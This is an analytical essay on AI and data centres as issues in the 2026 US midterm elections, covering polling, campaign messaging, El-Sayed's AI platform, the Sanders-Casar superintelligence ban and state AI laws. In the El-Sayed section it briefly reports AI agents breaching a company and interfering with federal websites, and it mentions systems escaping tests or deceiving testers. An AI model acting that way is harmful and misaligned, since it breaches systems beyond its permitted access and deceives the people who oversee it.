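This is weaker evidence than it sounds. About 76 percent of voters nationally opposed a data centre in their community, so any party that won comfortably would probably have won most of those voters. Majorities of all three groups were opposed: 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans. Most of those Republicans still voted Republican, so for them, at least, the issue did not outweigh party loyalty.

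*Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in the NBC exit poll were most concerned about the economy and heavily preferred Democrats on it and on almost every other issue. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports a 21-point Democratic lead on data centres among battleground voters, in a poll by Hart Research for the advocacy group Climate Power. That lead, like the Democrats' lead on AI in some of the autumn polls, may mostly reflect their general advantage.

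Individual races offer a slightly better test because candidates differed in how much they talked about the subject. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But Dave Vorland's analysis of advertising and results, cited in *Reason*, found that Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Just before the election, campaign operatives from both parties also told the *New York Post* that attacks on data centres were performing poorly with voters.

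Reason suggests that the ads failed to help because Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats with little to distinguish them. Democrats in difficult seats may also have been more likely to try the theme, in which case they would have done worse with or without it. Choosing between these explanations would require comparing candidates in similar districts, or showing the ads to a random subset of voters.

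The idea that AI fed into other grievances is plausible but difficult to test. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told a *Newsweek* webinar that voters weren't angry about any one thing happening with AI. Mills reports that he thought they were angry because the world seemed to be moving faster and slipping out of their control. The TrueDot.ai survey fits this, since 28 percent said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote and 23 percent cited the data centres themselves. But if AI mainly made people angrier about politicians and prices, they would tell a pollster that they had voted on those issues, and the poll wouldn't show AI's contribution.

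The swing against the president's party was so broad that Democrats would very probably have won the House even if AI had not been an issue. Whether AI changed the result in a few close races is much less certain.

### Could a small group of committed voters be enough?

Brad Carson, who leads Public First, a network of political committees that supports AI safety, describes politics as "stitching together intense voters", even if they are a small part of the electorate. By that argument, AI could matter in elections without being a top issue for most people. Hashim and colleagues compare AI with gun safety and abortion, which they write have never been top-five issues for most voters but each have enough single-issue supporters to swing elections.

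Political scientists call a group like this an issue public, meaning people who care intensely about one subject even if most of the electorate does not. Researchers have found mixed evidence that people vote on the issues they call important. *New Measures of Issue Salience* (Niemi and Bartels, 1985) used new questions from American election surveys in 1979 and 1980 to measure how important different issues were to each respondent. It found no sign that people judging candidates gave extra weight to the issues they rated as more important. Bélanger and Meguid cite other studies, including work by the psychologist Jon Krosnick from 1988 and 1990, in which importance did strengthen an issue's effect on the vote. The findings may differ partly because it is easy to tell an interviewer that an issue is very important. The 42 percent who said this about limiting data centres are therefore not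 the kind of issue public Carson needs.

A committed group could still make up for its small size. Suppose that 3 percent of voters care most about AI, that they favour one party by 60 points, and that half of them vote differently because of it. By the earlier formula, the party gains 0.9 percent of the vote, enough to decide a very close race. If the share of voters is instead the New York Times/Siena figure of under 0.5 percent, the party gains less than 0.15 percent under the same generous assumptions.

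Brown won the Ohio Senate race by about five points. If AI or data centres had been the top issue for 1 percent of Ohio's voters, and all of them had switched to him from Husted, he would still have won by about three points without those switches. Data centres could have decided the race only by influencing many people who also had other reasons to vote for Brown.

The comparison with guns and abortion is also weak because voters who care about those issues know which party agrees with them. In NBC's March poll, most voters preferred neither party on AI. A voter who cares intensely about AI risk but sees no difference between the parties has no reason to switch parties over it. The Canadian study suggests that this lack of preference matters. Nearly a third of respondents in 1997 did not name a party as best on crime, and trusting a party on crime had no significant effect on the vote for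 three of the five parties, however important people thought the issue was.

People who name AI as their top issue may also prefer different candidates, because opponents of a local data centre and people who fear losing control of AI don't always want the same thing. Carson's "stitching together" would mean finding a candidate both groups could support.

His argument is stronger in primaries. If 2,000 people in a district will vote on AI alone, they make up 1 percent of 200,000 voters in a general election but 4 percent of 50,000 in a primary. In a primary, they also don't have to abandon their party to vote on AI, since all the candidates belong to it. A small group that votes on one issue is therefore more likely to influence whom a party nominates than which party wins.

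Voters may also want a party to act on AI even if they don't vote on it. In Cygnal's post-election poll, AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, but when asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and pharmaceutical companies. Democrats could probably regulate AI companies without losing many votes, but to gain many they would have to connect AI to something people already vote on, such as prices or jobs.

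## How AI risk is joined to data centres, jobs and children

Campaigns in 2026 connected AI to issues people already vote on, mostly electricity bills, tax breaks and distrust of large technology companies. Very few mentioned the risk of AI causing a catastrophe. One exception was Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, who wanted to pause frontier AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.

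### What campaigns said about AI

Democrats who might run for president in 2028 talked about technology much more as the year went on. The research firm Upswing analysed nearly 30,000 posts on X from accounts linked to 21 of them, and 3,868 press releases from 16 officeholders, all dated between 1 January and 15 October. Mills and Curi report that mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases, where only jobs and the economy came up more often.

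But the mentions were mostly about data centres and phone bans in schools. Classroom phone bans appeal to many parents, but they have little to do with AI and nothing to do with losing control of it. Second place for "tech" therefore overstates how much these Democrats talked about AI, and overstates their interest in AI risk even more. Upswing did the work for Reset Tech, which wants more regulation and benefits if ambitious Democrats appear to want it too.

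The party's official advice to its allies on AI and data centres was mostly about money. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which runs the party's House campaigns, can't privately coordinate ads with super PACs, so it posts the messages it would like them to use on its public website, in what campaign staff call a "red box". Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, found references to AI and data centres in the red boxes for almost half of the key battleground races. According to Hashim and colleagues, the references focused on Republicans who "backed a bill to give data center developers $80b in tax breaks", a criticism that even someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible could agree with.

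Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) identified 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones that advertised on "tech accountability" between July and October. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption, such as technology executives' donations to Trump. Some candidates called for protecting children online, and some warned about AI's dangers. The group found ads by searching for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online". None of the terms refers to catastrophe, so the search could easily have missed an ad about AI and biological weapons that didn't also attack big technology companies.

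A *Washington Post* analysis that Hashim and colleagues cite ranked technology and AI sixth among the topics on which Democrats spent advertising money, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime. That is high for a subject that barely featured in earlier elections. But the category combines AI with other technology, so the ranking doesn't show how much of the money went on AI risk.

Ads about data centres are easier to track. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), an NPR story using figures from the advertising tracker AdImpact, reports spending of more than $45 million on them between January and August. Democrats and Republicans spent almost equal amounts and largely made the same argument, that data centres get too many tax breaks, raise bills and need limits.

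The equal spending is a little misleading because more than half of the Republican money went to Georgia, where outside groups used data centres to attack Burt Jones, a Republican candidate for governor who lost his party's runoff in June. Outside Georgia, Republicans probably spent much less than Democrats, though they started to catch up in the autumn. In Wisconsin's race for governor, a group supporting the Democrat, David Crowley, promised that he would "stop AI data centers from making your energy bills skyrocket". AdImpact quotes an ad by his Republican opponent, Tom Tiffany, that called him "Data center David Crowley" and warned of dry lakes and paved-over farms.

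The parties differed more when they discussed AI itself. On PBS, an analyst of campaign websites described a different theme for each party, neither of them about catastrophe. Republicans tended to talk about beating China, while Democrats were more negative and complained about things like "AI slop", the low-quality material that AI produces in bulk.

Even the super PACs set up to influence AI policy often avoided the subject in their ads. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The funders apparently thought appeals to party loyalty would win more votes than talking about AI policy.

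### Candidates who campaigned on catastrophe

El-Sayed, a progressive doctor, raised catastrophic risk before he won his party's nomination. In June 2026 he was competing with Mallory McMorrow and Haley Stevens, who proposed more conventional safeguards. Gibbons (2026) reports in *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI* that El-Sayed argued AI firms needed public ownership because no other industry could "cause human demise" on such a scale. In September he discussed "existential risk" with students at Michigan State University, according to Roth (2026) in *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI*.

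El-Sayed's platform developed in three stages. In January he published terms that data centres would have to meet, so that communities could decide what companies built and what residents got in return. Abdul for U.S. Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), published in June, turned to jobs and ownership. It proposed that the public own half of the largest AI companies and receive an annual dividend. A tax on automation would pay for retraining and wage insurance, and the public would appoint or elect a majority of the board at every frontier lab. El-Sayed compared the threat to jobs with the automation of Michigan's car industry in the 1980s. Safety was the document's third topic.

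Safety came first in October, in Abdul for U.S. Senate's *AI Under Control* (2026). El-Sayed opened with recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and interfered with federal agencies' websites. His main proposals were:

- an immediate pause on training and releasing the most powerful systems, which would last until independent scientists certified that they were safe
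- a permanent ban on superintelligence and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces better AI
- a "kill switch" that lets developers shut down their most powerful systems, with regular drills to prove that it works
- a cabinet-level safety agency with power to inspect labs and block releases
- a duty to tell the government within 24 hours when a system escapes its test environment or deceives its testers

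These proposals are clearly about AI risk, and they go further than the bill to ban superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced in September. They are also less precise than they look. El-Sayed wanted development to stop until safeguards ensured that "all risks to human safety are eliminated", a standard that cars and medicines don't meet. A pause with that condition might never end, whereas scientists could certify a system as safe enough while some risks remained.

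Although El-Sayed wanted to halt frontier AI, he did not make AI his signature issue. When he published the October plan, his website listed money in politics, household finances and Medicare for All as his three priorities. The Michigan result is also poor evidence of what voters thought of the plan, because the national swing to Democrats was so broad.

In Montana, one campaign ad featured Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, warning that AI might cause human extinction. Hashim and colleagues mention it as a surprising example, without naming the candidate or who paid for it. Somebody evidently thought the message was worth trying, but the ad isn't evidence that it worked. The two candidates for the state's first congressional district argued about a more familiar concern when they debated in October, each accusing the other of being too soft on data centres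 (Lloyd, 2026, *Sparks fly between Flint and Forstag in MT-01 debate*).

### Changing what an election is about

In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), the political scientist William Riker argued that a politician who is losing on the current issue can sometimes win by raising a different one that divides the majority. He called this skill "heresthetic". One of his main examples was the expansion of slavery in the United States. The Democrats' opponents had kept losing on economic questions, but this issue split northern Democrats from southern ones and helped Abraham Lincoln win in 1860.

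Suppose, with invented figures, that 53 of 100 voters prefer the Republican on taxes and 47 prefer the Democrat. Fifteen of those Republican voters want tougher rules for AI companies than their candidate does, and five of the Democratic voters want looser ones. If a share *s* of these 20 people vote on AI instead of taxes, the Democrat's total becomes:

47 + 15*s* − 5*s* = 47 + 10*s*

The Democrat wins if *s* is more than 0.3, so fewer than a third of the people who disagree with their own candidate need to change their vote. But if the Republican also promises tougher rules, the 15 no longer have a reason to switch and the Democrat loses again.

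Something like this happened with data centres. *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive* (Isenstadt, 2026) reports that in August the Senate Republicans' campaign committee called data centres "a sleeper issue for the entire election cycle". Republican candidates quickly changed their message. El-Sayed's opponent, Mike Rogers, called for a one-year moratorium on data centres in Michigan (Newsweek, *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk*, 2026).

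Republicans would find it harder to copy a Democratic message about AI risk. According to El-Sayed's campaign, Rogers dismissed fears about AI as "fearmongering" and Trump called the idea of an existential threat a "hoax". A Republican who took up the issue would have to contradict the president. So AI risk might divide the parties more sharply than data centres do, although far fewer people would vote on it. In the invented example, *s* would be close to zero.

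Riker's argument also suggests that the party losing on the old issues has the most to gain from a new one. In 2026 that was the Republicans, since voters preferred Democrats on almost every issue. Democrats could win on prices, so they had less reason to take a chance on an unfamiliar subject.

Bundling AI with prices or corruption is less risky for a candidate than dropping those issues to talk about AI. Data centres suit this well because people can see them. The Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they are "a physical manifestation" of Silicon Valley's excesses: billionaires build them, so they feed existing suspicion of Big Tech. Many of the companies that build them also develop frontier models or own large stakes in the firms that do, so a resident worried about her electricity bill and a researcher worried about extinction can oppose the same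 company.

The number of campaigns that made this connection is weaker evidence of its appeal than it seems, because they didn't make it independently. The party's House committee was publicly recommending the theme, and campaign consultants copy one another. Tech Oversight calls it "profound and decisive" that more than 130 campaigns reached the same conclusion, since campaigns test messages carefully before paying for ads. But Tech Oversight has an interest in persuading the winners that they owe their seats to its issue.

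Combining AI risk with other issues can also drive away some supporters. El-Sayed combined a pause on frontier AI with public ownership, a new tax and a cash dividend. Someone who fears losing control of AI but dislikes state ownership of companies would have trouble supporting the whole plan. Most voters want to keep AI under human control, but that goal becomes more divisive when it is tied to an argument about who should own the companies. The division might not be strictly partisan, since Gibbons notes that Trump had also shown interest in public ownership.

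### Would voters support slowing, testing or banning advanced AI?

In polls, most Americans favour strict rules for advanced AI. The AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that advocates tighter regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and found that 68 percent supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before companies could release them widely. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 76 percent of Democrats, 64 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of independents were in favour. Just over a week earlier, Trump had signed an order asking developers to submit models for review voluntarily. Some Republicans may have thought they were supporting his policy, though a formal review could be much stricter.

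Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 percent also opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The firm sells communications advice, so it benefits when companies worry about public opinion. Its commentary about businesses having a "trust deficit" therefore calls for caution, but the question about superintelligence seems reasonably direct.

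Majority support for a stance as radical as El-Sayed's is striking, but neither poll shows how much would remain after an opponent argued that a ban would let China build superintelligence first or would delay new medicines.

A third poll used a more loaded contrast. Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had lost a race for Congress after the AI industry made him a top target, commissioned a survey of 1,502 registered voters for his new organisation. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that half thought AI was moving too fast, and that voters in both parties wanted the public to decide its future rather than Silicon Valley billionaires. Few people would side with the billionaires, so the second finding probably reflects dislike of the rich as well as views on AI. A candidate who used Bores's message would be combining AI with resentment of billionaires, which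 may be why it tests well. AI ranked last among the 13 issues that respondents said they cared about.

### Does a vote against data centres help regulate frontier AI?

In June, Monterey Park, California, apparently became the first city to ban data centres permanently by popular vote. Voters passed more local ballot measures against data centres on 3 November. These measures determine where companies may build, but do not address what tests an AI model should pass before its release.

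Some winning candidates also claimed a mandate on data centres. In *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*, Hendrix (2026) collected victory speeches from around the country. Sherrod Brown of Ohio told supporters, "I do not work for data centers", and Annie Andrews of South Carolina promised that local people, not billionaires and data centre companies, would make decisions about their communities. Hendrix was looking for remarks about technology, so the collection can't show how often winners made them, but it suggests what these senators may feel they promised. In *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, Aronoff (2026) argues that data centres played a part in a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's second district. If the new member agrees, helping constituents with noise and pollution will seem more urgent than regulating frontier models.

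States hold most of the power to act on data centres. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told NPR that the federal government "doesn't really play a role" in permitting them. Races for governor accounted for about $32 million of the $45 million in ads that NPR counted. A party could keep all its promises on data centres through governors and state legislatures without passing any rule on frontier AI.

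Limits on data centres could still slow frontier AI, because companies need enormous computing power to train and run their models. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would halt construction of AI infrastructure while the government set up reviews of AI products. But a halt in one state mostly moves construction to another, and even a national halt would leave existing data centres running.

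The popular complaints can also be resolved without restricting frontier AI. A Republican operative told NPR that the most popular answer the party had seen was to allow data centres "as long as they pay for their own energy". If companies agreed to pay, many voters might be satisfied, and AI risk would lose the political support it had drawn from the issue. Some Democratic groups may also prefer a modest settlement. Shaw (2026) reports in *House Dems’ Super PAC Attacks Republicans Over Data Center Money* that the super PAC supporting House Democrats attacked Republicans over data centre money while taking millions from the industry's executives and investors.

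Preemption may be a better way to connect voters' existing concerns to frontier AI, because it determines whether state AI laws survive. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In late October 2026 a Democratic group called Tomorrow Together announced $4 million of ads against four House Republicans who had voted for the bill. The group had commissioned Workbench Strategy to poll the four districts. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports that voters there were more concerned about efforts to block state AI rules than about data centres, and that they trusted Democrats more to hold AI executives accountable, by 7 to 10 points.

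The poll is useful because it compares two messages directly, but it comes from a group that was about to spend millions on one of them, and it covers only four swing districts. The ads simplified the vote, since the ban was one part of a large budget bill that Republicans had many other reasons to support. Even so, the attack was harder to answer than one about data centres. Tom Barrett of Michigan, one of the four Republicans, had criticised "big tech billionaires" and introduced a bill to preserve local control over data centres, but he had voted to stop states from regulating AI.

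## Democrats who push AI safety and what divides them

Many leading Democrats now call advanced AI a danger to humanity, but they disagree about what to do. Some want to ban superintelligence, some want independent inspectors inside AI companies, and others would start with disclosure rules and protections for children. Three days after the midterms, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) quoted a party insider: "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark."

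### Parties as coalitions of groups

*A Theory of Political Parties* (2012), by Kathleen Bawn and five co-authors, describes an American party as a coalition of interest groups and activists who each want particular policies. The groups use nominations to put reliable politicians into office. They can often get more than most voters would choose, because voters don't follow policy closely. The paper calls this inattention the "electoral blind spot".

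Other political scientists, including Anthony Downs and John Aldrich, give office holders the leading role. McCarty and Schickler (2018) contrast them with Bawn's school, which sees successful politicians mainly as agents of the groups. Groups still matter if politicians lead. Protect Democracy's *How Did We Get Here* says ambitious politicians have to attend to groups' interests to achieve their own goals.

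If politicians lead in choosing a party's issues, Democrats have little to gain yet from taking up AI risk, since only 1 to 3 percent of voters named AI or data centres as their top issue in 2026. If organised groups lead, low attention is less of an obstacle, because a well-organised group can win a policy that few voters are watching, though the AI industry could use the same inattention to block it.

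In *Party Position Change in American Politics*, David Karol (2009), one of Bawn's co-authors, argues that the speed and stability of a party's change in position depend on which groups are involved. Sometimes a group already in the coalition changes its mind, as labour unions did when they turned against free trade and Democrats followed. Sometimes a party takes in a new group, as Republicans did with opponents of abortion and gun control. On "groupless" issues, where no part of the coalition has strong demands, leaders can experiment to attract voters. They can change position quickly and can also reverse themselves, because no group will punish them.

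AI risk still looks mostly groupless for Democrats. Unions and environmental organisations have other priorities, and AI safety groups are young and tend to court both parties. Democrats' positions on it may therefore change quickly and not last. Karol also found that sitting politicians who changed their minds accounted for more party change than scholars had recognised, and several Democrats have already changed their minds on AI.

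### What each camp wants

Progressives have the clearest programme. Irwin and colleagues describe it as moratoriums and worker protections, usually with new taxes, and name Senator Bernie Sanders as its ideological leader. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed one such tax plan in August with Representative Sara Jacobs. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026) report in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* that Casar has urged Democrats to become "AI populists". He put economic concerns ahead of safety, arguing that AI would enrich a handful of billionaires and leave millions of other people "poorer, less safe and less free".

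The progressive programme has a tension between sharing in AI companies' profits and restricting their products. In June, Sanders introduced a bill for a public investment fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. If the fund held that stock, its value would rise when the companies did well and presumably fall if the government banned their most ambitious products. Sanders could reply that the public should own a share of whatever AI the law allows. But a government that relied on the fund's income would have a reason to allow more AI.

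Members close to AI safety groups want independent audits of frontier models and tighter limits on exporting advanced chips to adversaries. These demands are narrower than Sanders's and much more clearly about AI risk. Chip controls also appeal to people who mainly worry about China, so they may be easier to pass with Republican votes.

Business-friendly Democrats tend to want milder versions of progressive ideas. Progressives would halt data centres and ban some AI development. Business-friendly Democrats would instead have data centre developers sign agreements that benefit the surrounding community, and would "pace" AI development. Politicians like that word, probably partly because it could mean anything from a strict licensing system to a request that companies be careful.

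Irwin and colleagues also describe Democrats who would start with the "low hanging fruit", such as making California and New York's existing disclosure rules national law or limiting addictive features aimed at children. Disclosure rules bear directly on AI risk because regulators can't respond to a dangerous incident they never hear about. But Democrats could pass limits on addictive features and campaign on "AI safety" without having done anything about catastrophe.

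The camps overlap, and a member can support audits, taxes and child safety together. But their proposals differ a lot in how many votes they can win. With 260 House seats, Democrats could lose 42 of their own members and still pass a bill without Republican votes if everyone voted. Disclosure rules would probably pass under those conditions, but a ban on superintelligence might not.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

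Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September. Industry and government figures were already calling for a pause on the most advanced development, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would do four main things:

- ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence
- pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place
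- have the agency monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence
- commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through treaties, work with allies and export controls

People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

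The definition of superintelligence matters most, because that ban would be permanent. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

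The first test is surprisingly broad because a system only has to match people across many tasks, and a court might decide that some models already on sale do. Most people who use the word "superintelligence" mean something far beyond human ability, as Dahlkamp and Brugger did when they reported the plan three weeks earlier. The second test is closer to what people fear about AI, but it would be hard to apply because testers would need to show that a system could overthrow a government without letting it try.

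Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of the time. It has a better chance in the new Congress, but President Trump could veto it, and much of the Democratic caucus has not endorsed it. But several employees of leading AI companies backed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer, who said the current path would most likely end in "existential catastrophe".

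Critics of any such ban ask what would stop China. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison is reasonable on motives, since neither superpower wanted nuclear war. But compliance may be harder to check with AI. Inspectors could count missiles, whereas a country might be able to improve an AI system secretly in a data centre it also used for ordinary work.

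### What Democratic states have done

Democrats have a longer record on frontier AI in the states than in Congress. It began with SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and its co-sponsors included the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that warns AI could cause human extinction. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties.

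Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. In his veto message, he agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but argued that the bill regulated models by their size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. OpenAI and Meta had opposed the bill, as had several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna.

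A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement. Leading companies had already published safety plans voluntarily, so the new law burdened them much less than the earlier bill would have.

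New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Alex Bores sponsored it in the state assembly, and the AI industry opposed his later run for Congress. In December 2025, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was trying to turn the bill into a version of SB 53. She signed a weaker law that relies mainly on disclosure and has much smaller fines.

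In California and New York, Democratic legislators passed ambitious AI bills and Democratic governors cut them back. More recently, governors have supported stronger rules. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on transparency and independent audits, which restored part of what he had vetoed in 2024. Hochul now wants to build on the RAISE Act, and Illinois has the first state law to require annual independent safety audits of frontier AI labs, according to Trahan's *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026).

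These laws are the best evidence so far that Democrats will act on AI risk as well as talk about it. Newsom's record is especially informative because California has the most to lose if AI companies leave. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, argues that California's experience disproves the claim that rules would make America lose its lead over China, since many top companies remain in the state. Her argument is fair for disclosure rules, which are cheap to follow, but California's experience is weaker evidence about the effects of a licensing system or a pause.

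### Plans for the new Congress

Trahan's essay, published on 1 December, is one of the most detailed statements of what House Democrats might do. In the summer she introduced the FRONTIER Act with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, to set national safety and transparency requirements. She once thought such requirements were the best Democrats could hope for, but now calls them "table stakes". Her updated version would:

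- let independent evaluators work inside the largest AI companies
- require developers to report near misses as well as critical safety incidents
- let the government order specific fixes, or pause a model, if its developer fails to reduce a catastrophic risk adequately

Trahan's bill and Sanders's both allow a pause, but they put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Sanders's bill stops advanced AI development until the government has written its rules, then requires federal approval before each system is deployed. Trahan's lets companies continue unless the government finds that one of them has failed. Her approach will win more votes, but it depends on regulators noticing a problem in time, which is why her bill includes evaluators and reports of near misses. She cites recursive self-improvement as one reason for the update, and it could leave regulators very little time.

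Trahan is less convincing when she writes that it is "obvious that candidates who promised rules on AI won". Irwin and colleagues point out that many types of Democrats won in 2026 and that they agreed on little.

Other Democratic plans have less to do with catastrophe. Democrats are preparing bills to protect residents from higher energy prices and to define when AI companies are liable for harm, according to a Reuters report relayed by Wilkins (2026) in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*. Mills and Curi report that House Democrats have also drafted a resolution against government bailouts for AI companies. Irwin and colleagues expect investigations of the companies' recent hacking incidents and relationship with the White House.

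Of these, liability could reduce AI risk the most, because a company that must pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. But liability works better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and even after a smaller catastrophe, a company can't pay more than it owns. Damage far beyond its assets therefore costs it no more than damage that just bankrupts it.

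### Where the 2028 candidates stand

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, writing that the AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His post drew about 176 million views. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) reports that within a day at least 22 politicians, 19 of them Democrats, had responded by calling for legislation.

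Only weeks earlier, many possible presidential candidates had avoided the subject. Sanders had called on AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". When Otterbein and Thompson asked nearly 20 Democrats whether they agreed, none endorsed his proposal, and about half, including Newsom, Kamala Harris and Pete Buttigieg, didn't reply (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). By mid-September, Newsom and Buttigieg were calling for federal regulation.

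| Possible candidate | Position on AI risk in August and September 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gavin Newsom, governor of California | Signed two bills on transparency and independent audits, and urged the Trump administration to regulate | Beeton |
| JB Pritzker, governor of Illinois | Warned of "the threat AI poses to humanity" and called for immediate action from industry and Washington | Beeton |
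| Ro Khanna, representative from California | Wants a federal agency, and criminal penalties for releasing models without certification | Beeton |
| Pete Buttigieg, former transportation secretary | Wants federal regulation like that for nuclear energy or aviation | Beeton |
| Chris Murphy, senator from Connecticut | Wants rules that let research continue "in a way that doesn't destroy us" | Beeton |
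| Wes Moore, governor of Maryland | Announced a plan to regulate AI | Cappelletti |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, representative from New York | Supports pausing data centres, but did not endorse Sanders's pause on AI itself | Otterbein and Thompson |
| Rahm Emanuel, former mayor of Chicago | "A pause is fine — but then what?" | Otterbein and Thompson |
| Kamala Harris, former vice president | Did not reply when asked about a pause | Otterbein and Thompson |

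The August and September answers conflict less than they appear to. Otterbein and Thompson asked about halting the technology, while most of the September statements called for regulating it, and a candidate can support strict certification but still reject a pause. Even so, Coxon's post made the subject harder to avoid.

Khanna has changed the most. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and now wants to make it a crime to release an uncertified model, although he represents Silicon Valley. If he keeps to that position through a presidential primary, it will be stronger evidence than most of the other entries in the table. Posting on X to call for legislation is very easy for a politician, and several of these candidates did so in the same week.

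Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, has instead emphasised competition with China. Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025) reports that he declared in September 2025 that "together, we will defeat China in the battle for AI supremacy". Less than a year later, his administration was attacking "irresponsible" data centres. That reversal concerned local development and need not mean that he has changed his mind about frontier AI.

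Emanuel also drifted towards data centres in his answer. He said the real question was how to use the time a pause would provide, which is a sensible objection, but he then asked for a plan to meet America's energy needs.

### Groups competing to write the party's policy

Several organisations hope to settle the argument before the presidential primaries. Alumni of the Obama and Biden administrations launched the American Innovation Policy Forum in July to define a centre-left position on AI. According to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026), the forum planned to hold listening sessions around the country and bring communities' concerns to Washington. The alumni's reputation inside the party may make it easier for them than for outside campaigners to persuade its leaders. But the sessions will probably produce more complaints about jobs and bills than about losing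 control of AI.

Guardrails Action has been more confrontational. In October it warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). In Bawn's theory, groups win policies this way, by making support for those policies a condition of nomination. The threat will only work if the group can show that it has caused a candidate to lose a primary.

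Tomorrow Together spent $6.5 million in the midterms on behalf of candidates who wanted more regulation. Ten days after the election, it announced a research project on how to talk to voters about AI, with an initial budget of $1.1 million. One of the group's founders, Rob Flaherty, was a deputy manager of Harris's 2024 campaign. Maddie Kriger, its chief program officer, said that "more and worse AI incidents" were possible in the next year and that the group wanted to be ready for them.

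ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports Tomorrow Together's spending but not its donors. Whoever pays for message research can influence which messages are tested. A donor worried about catastrophe might want to learn how to explain the risk of losing control of AI, while one who dislikes big technology companies might be satisfied with more messages attacking billionaires.

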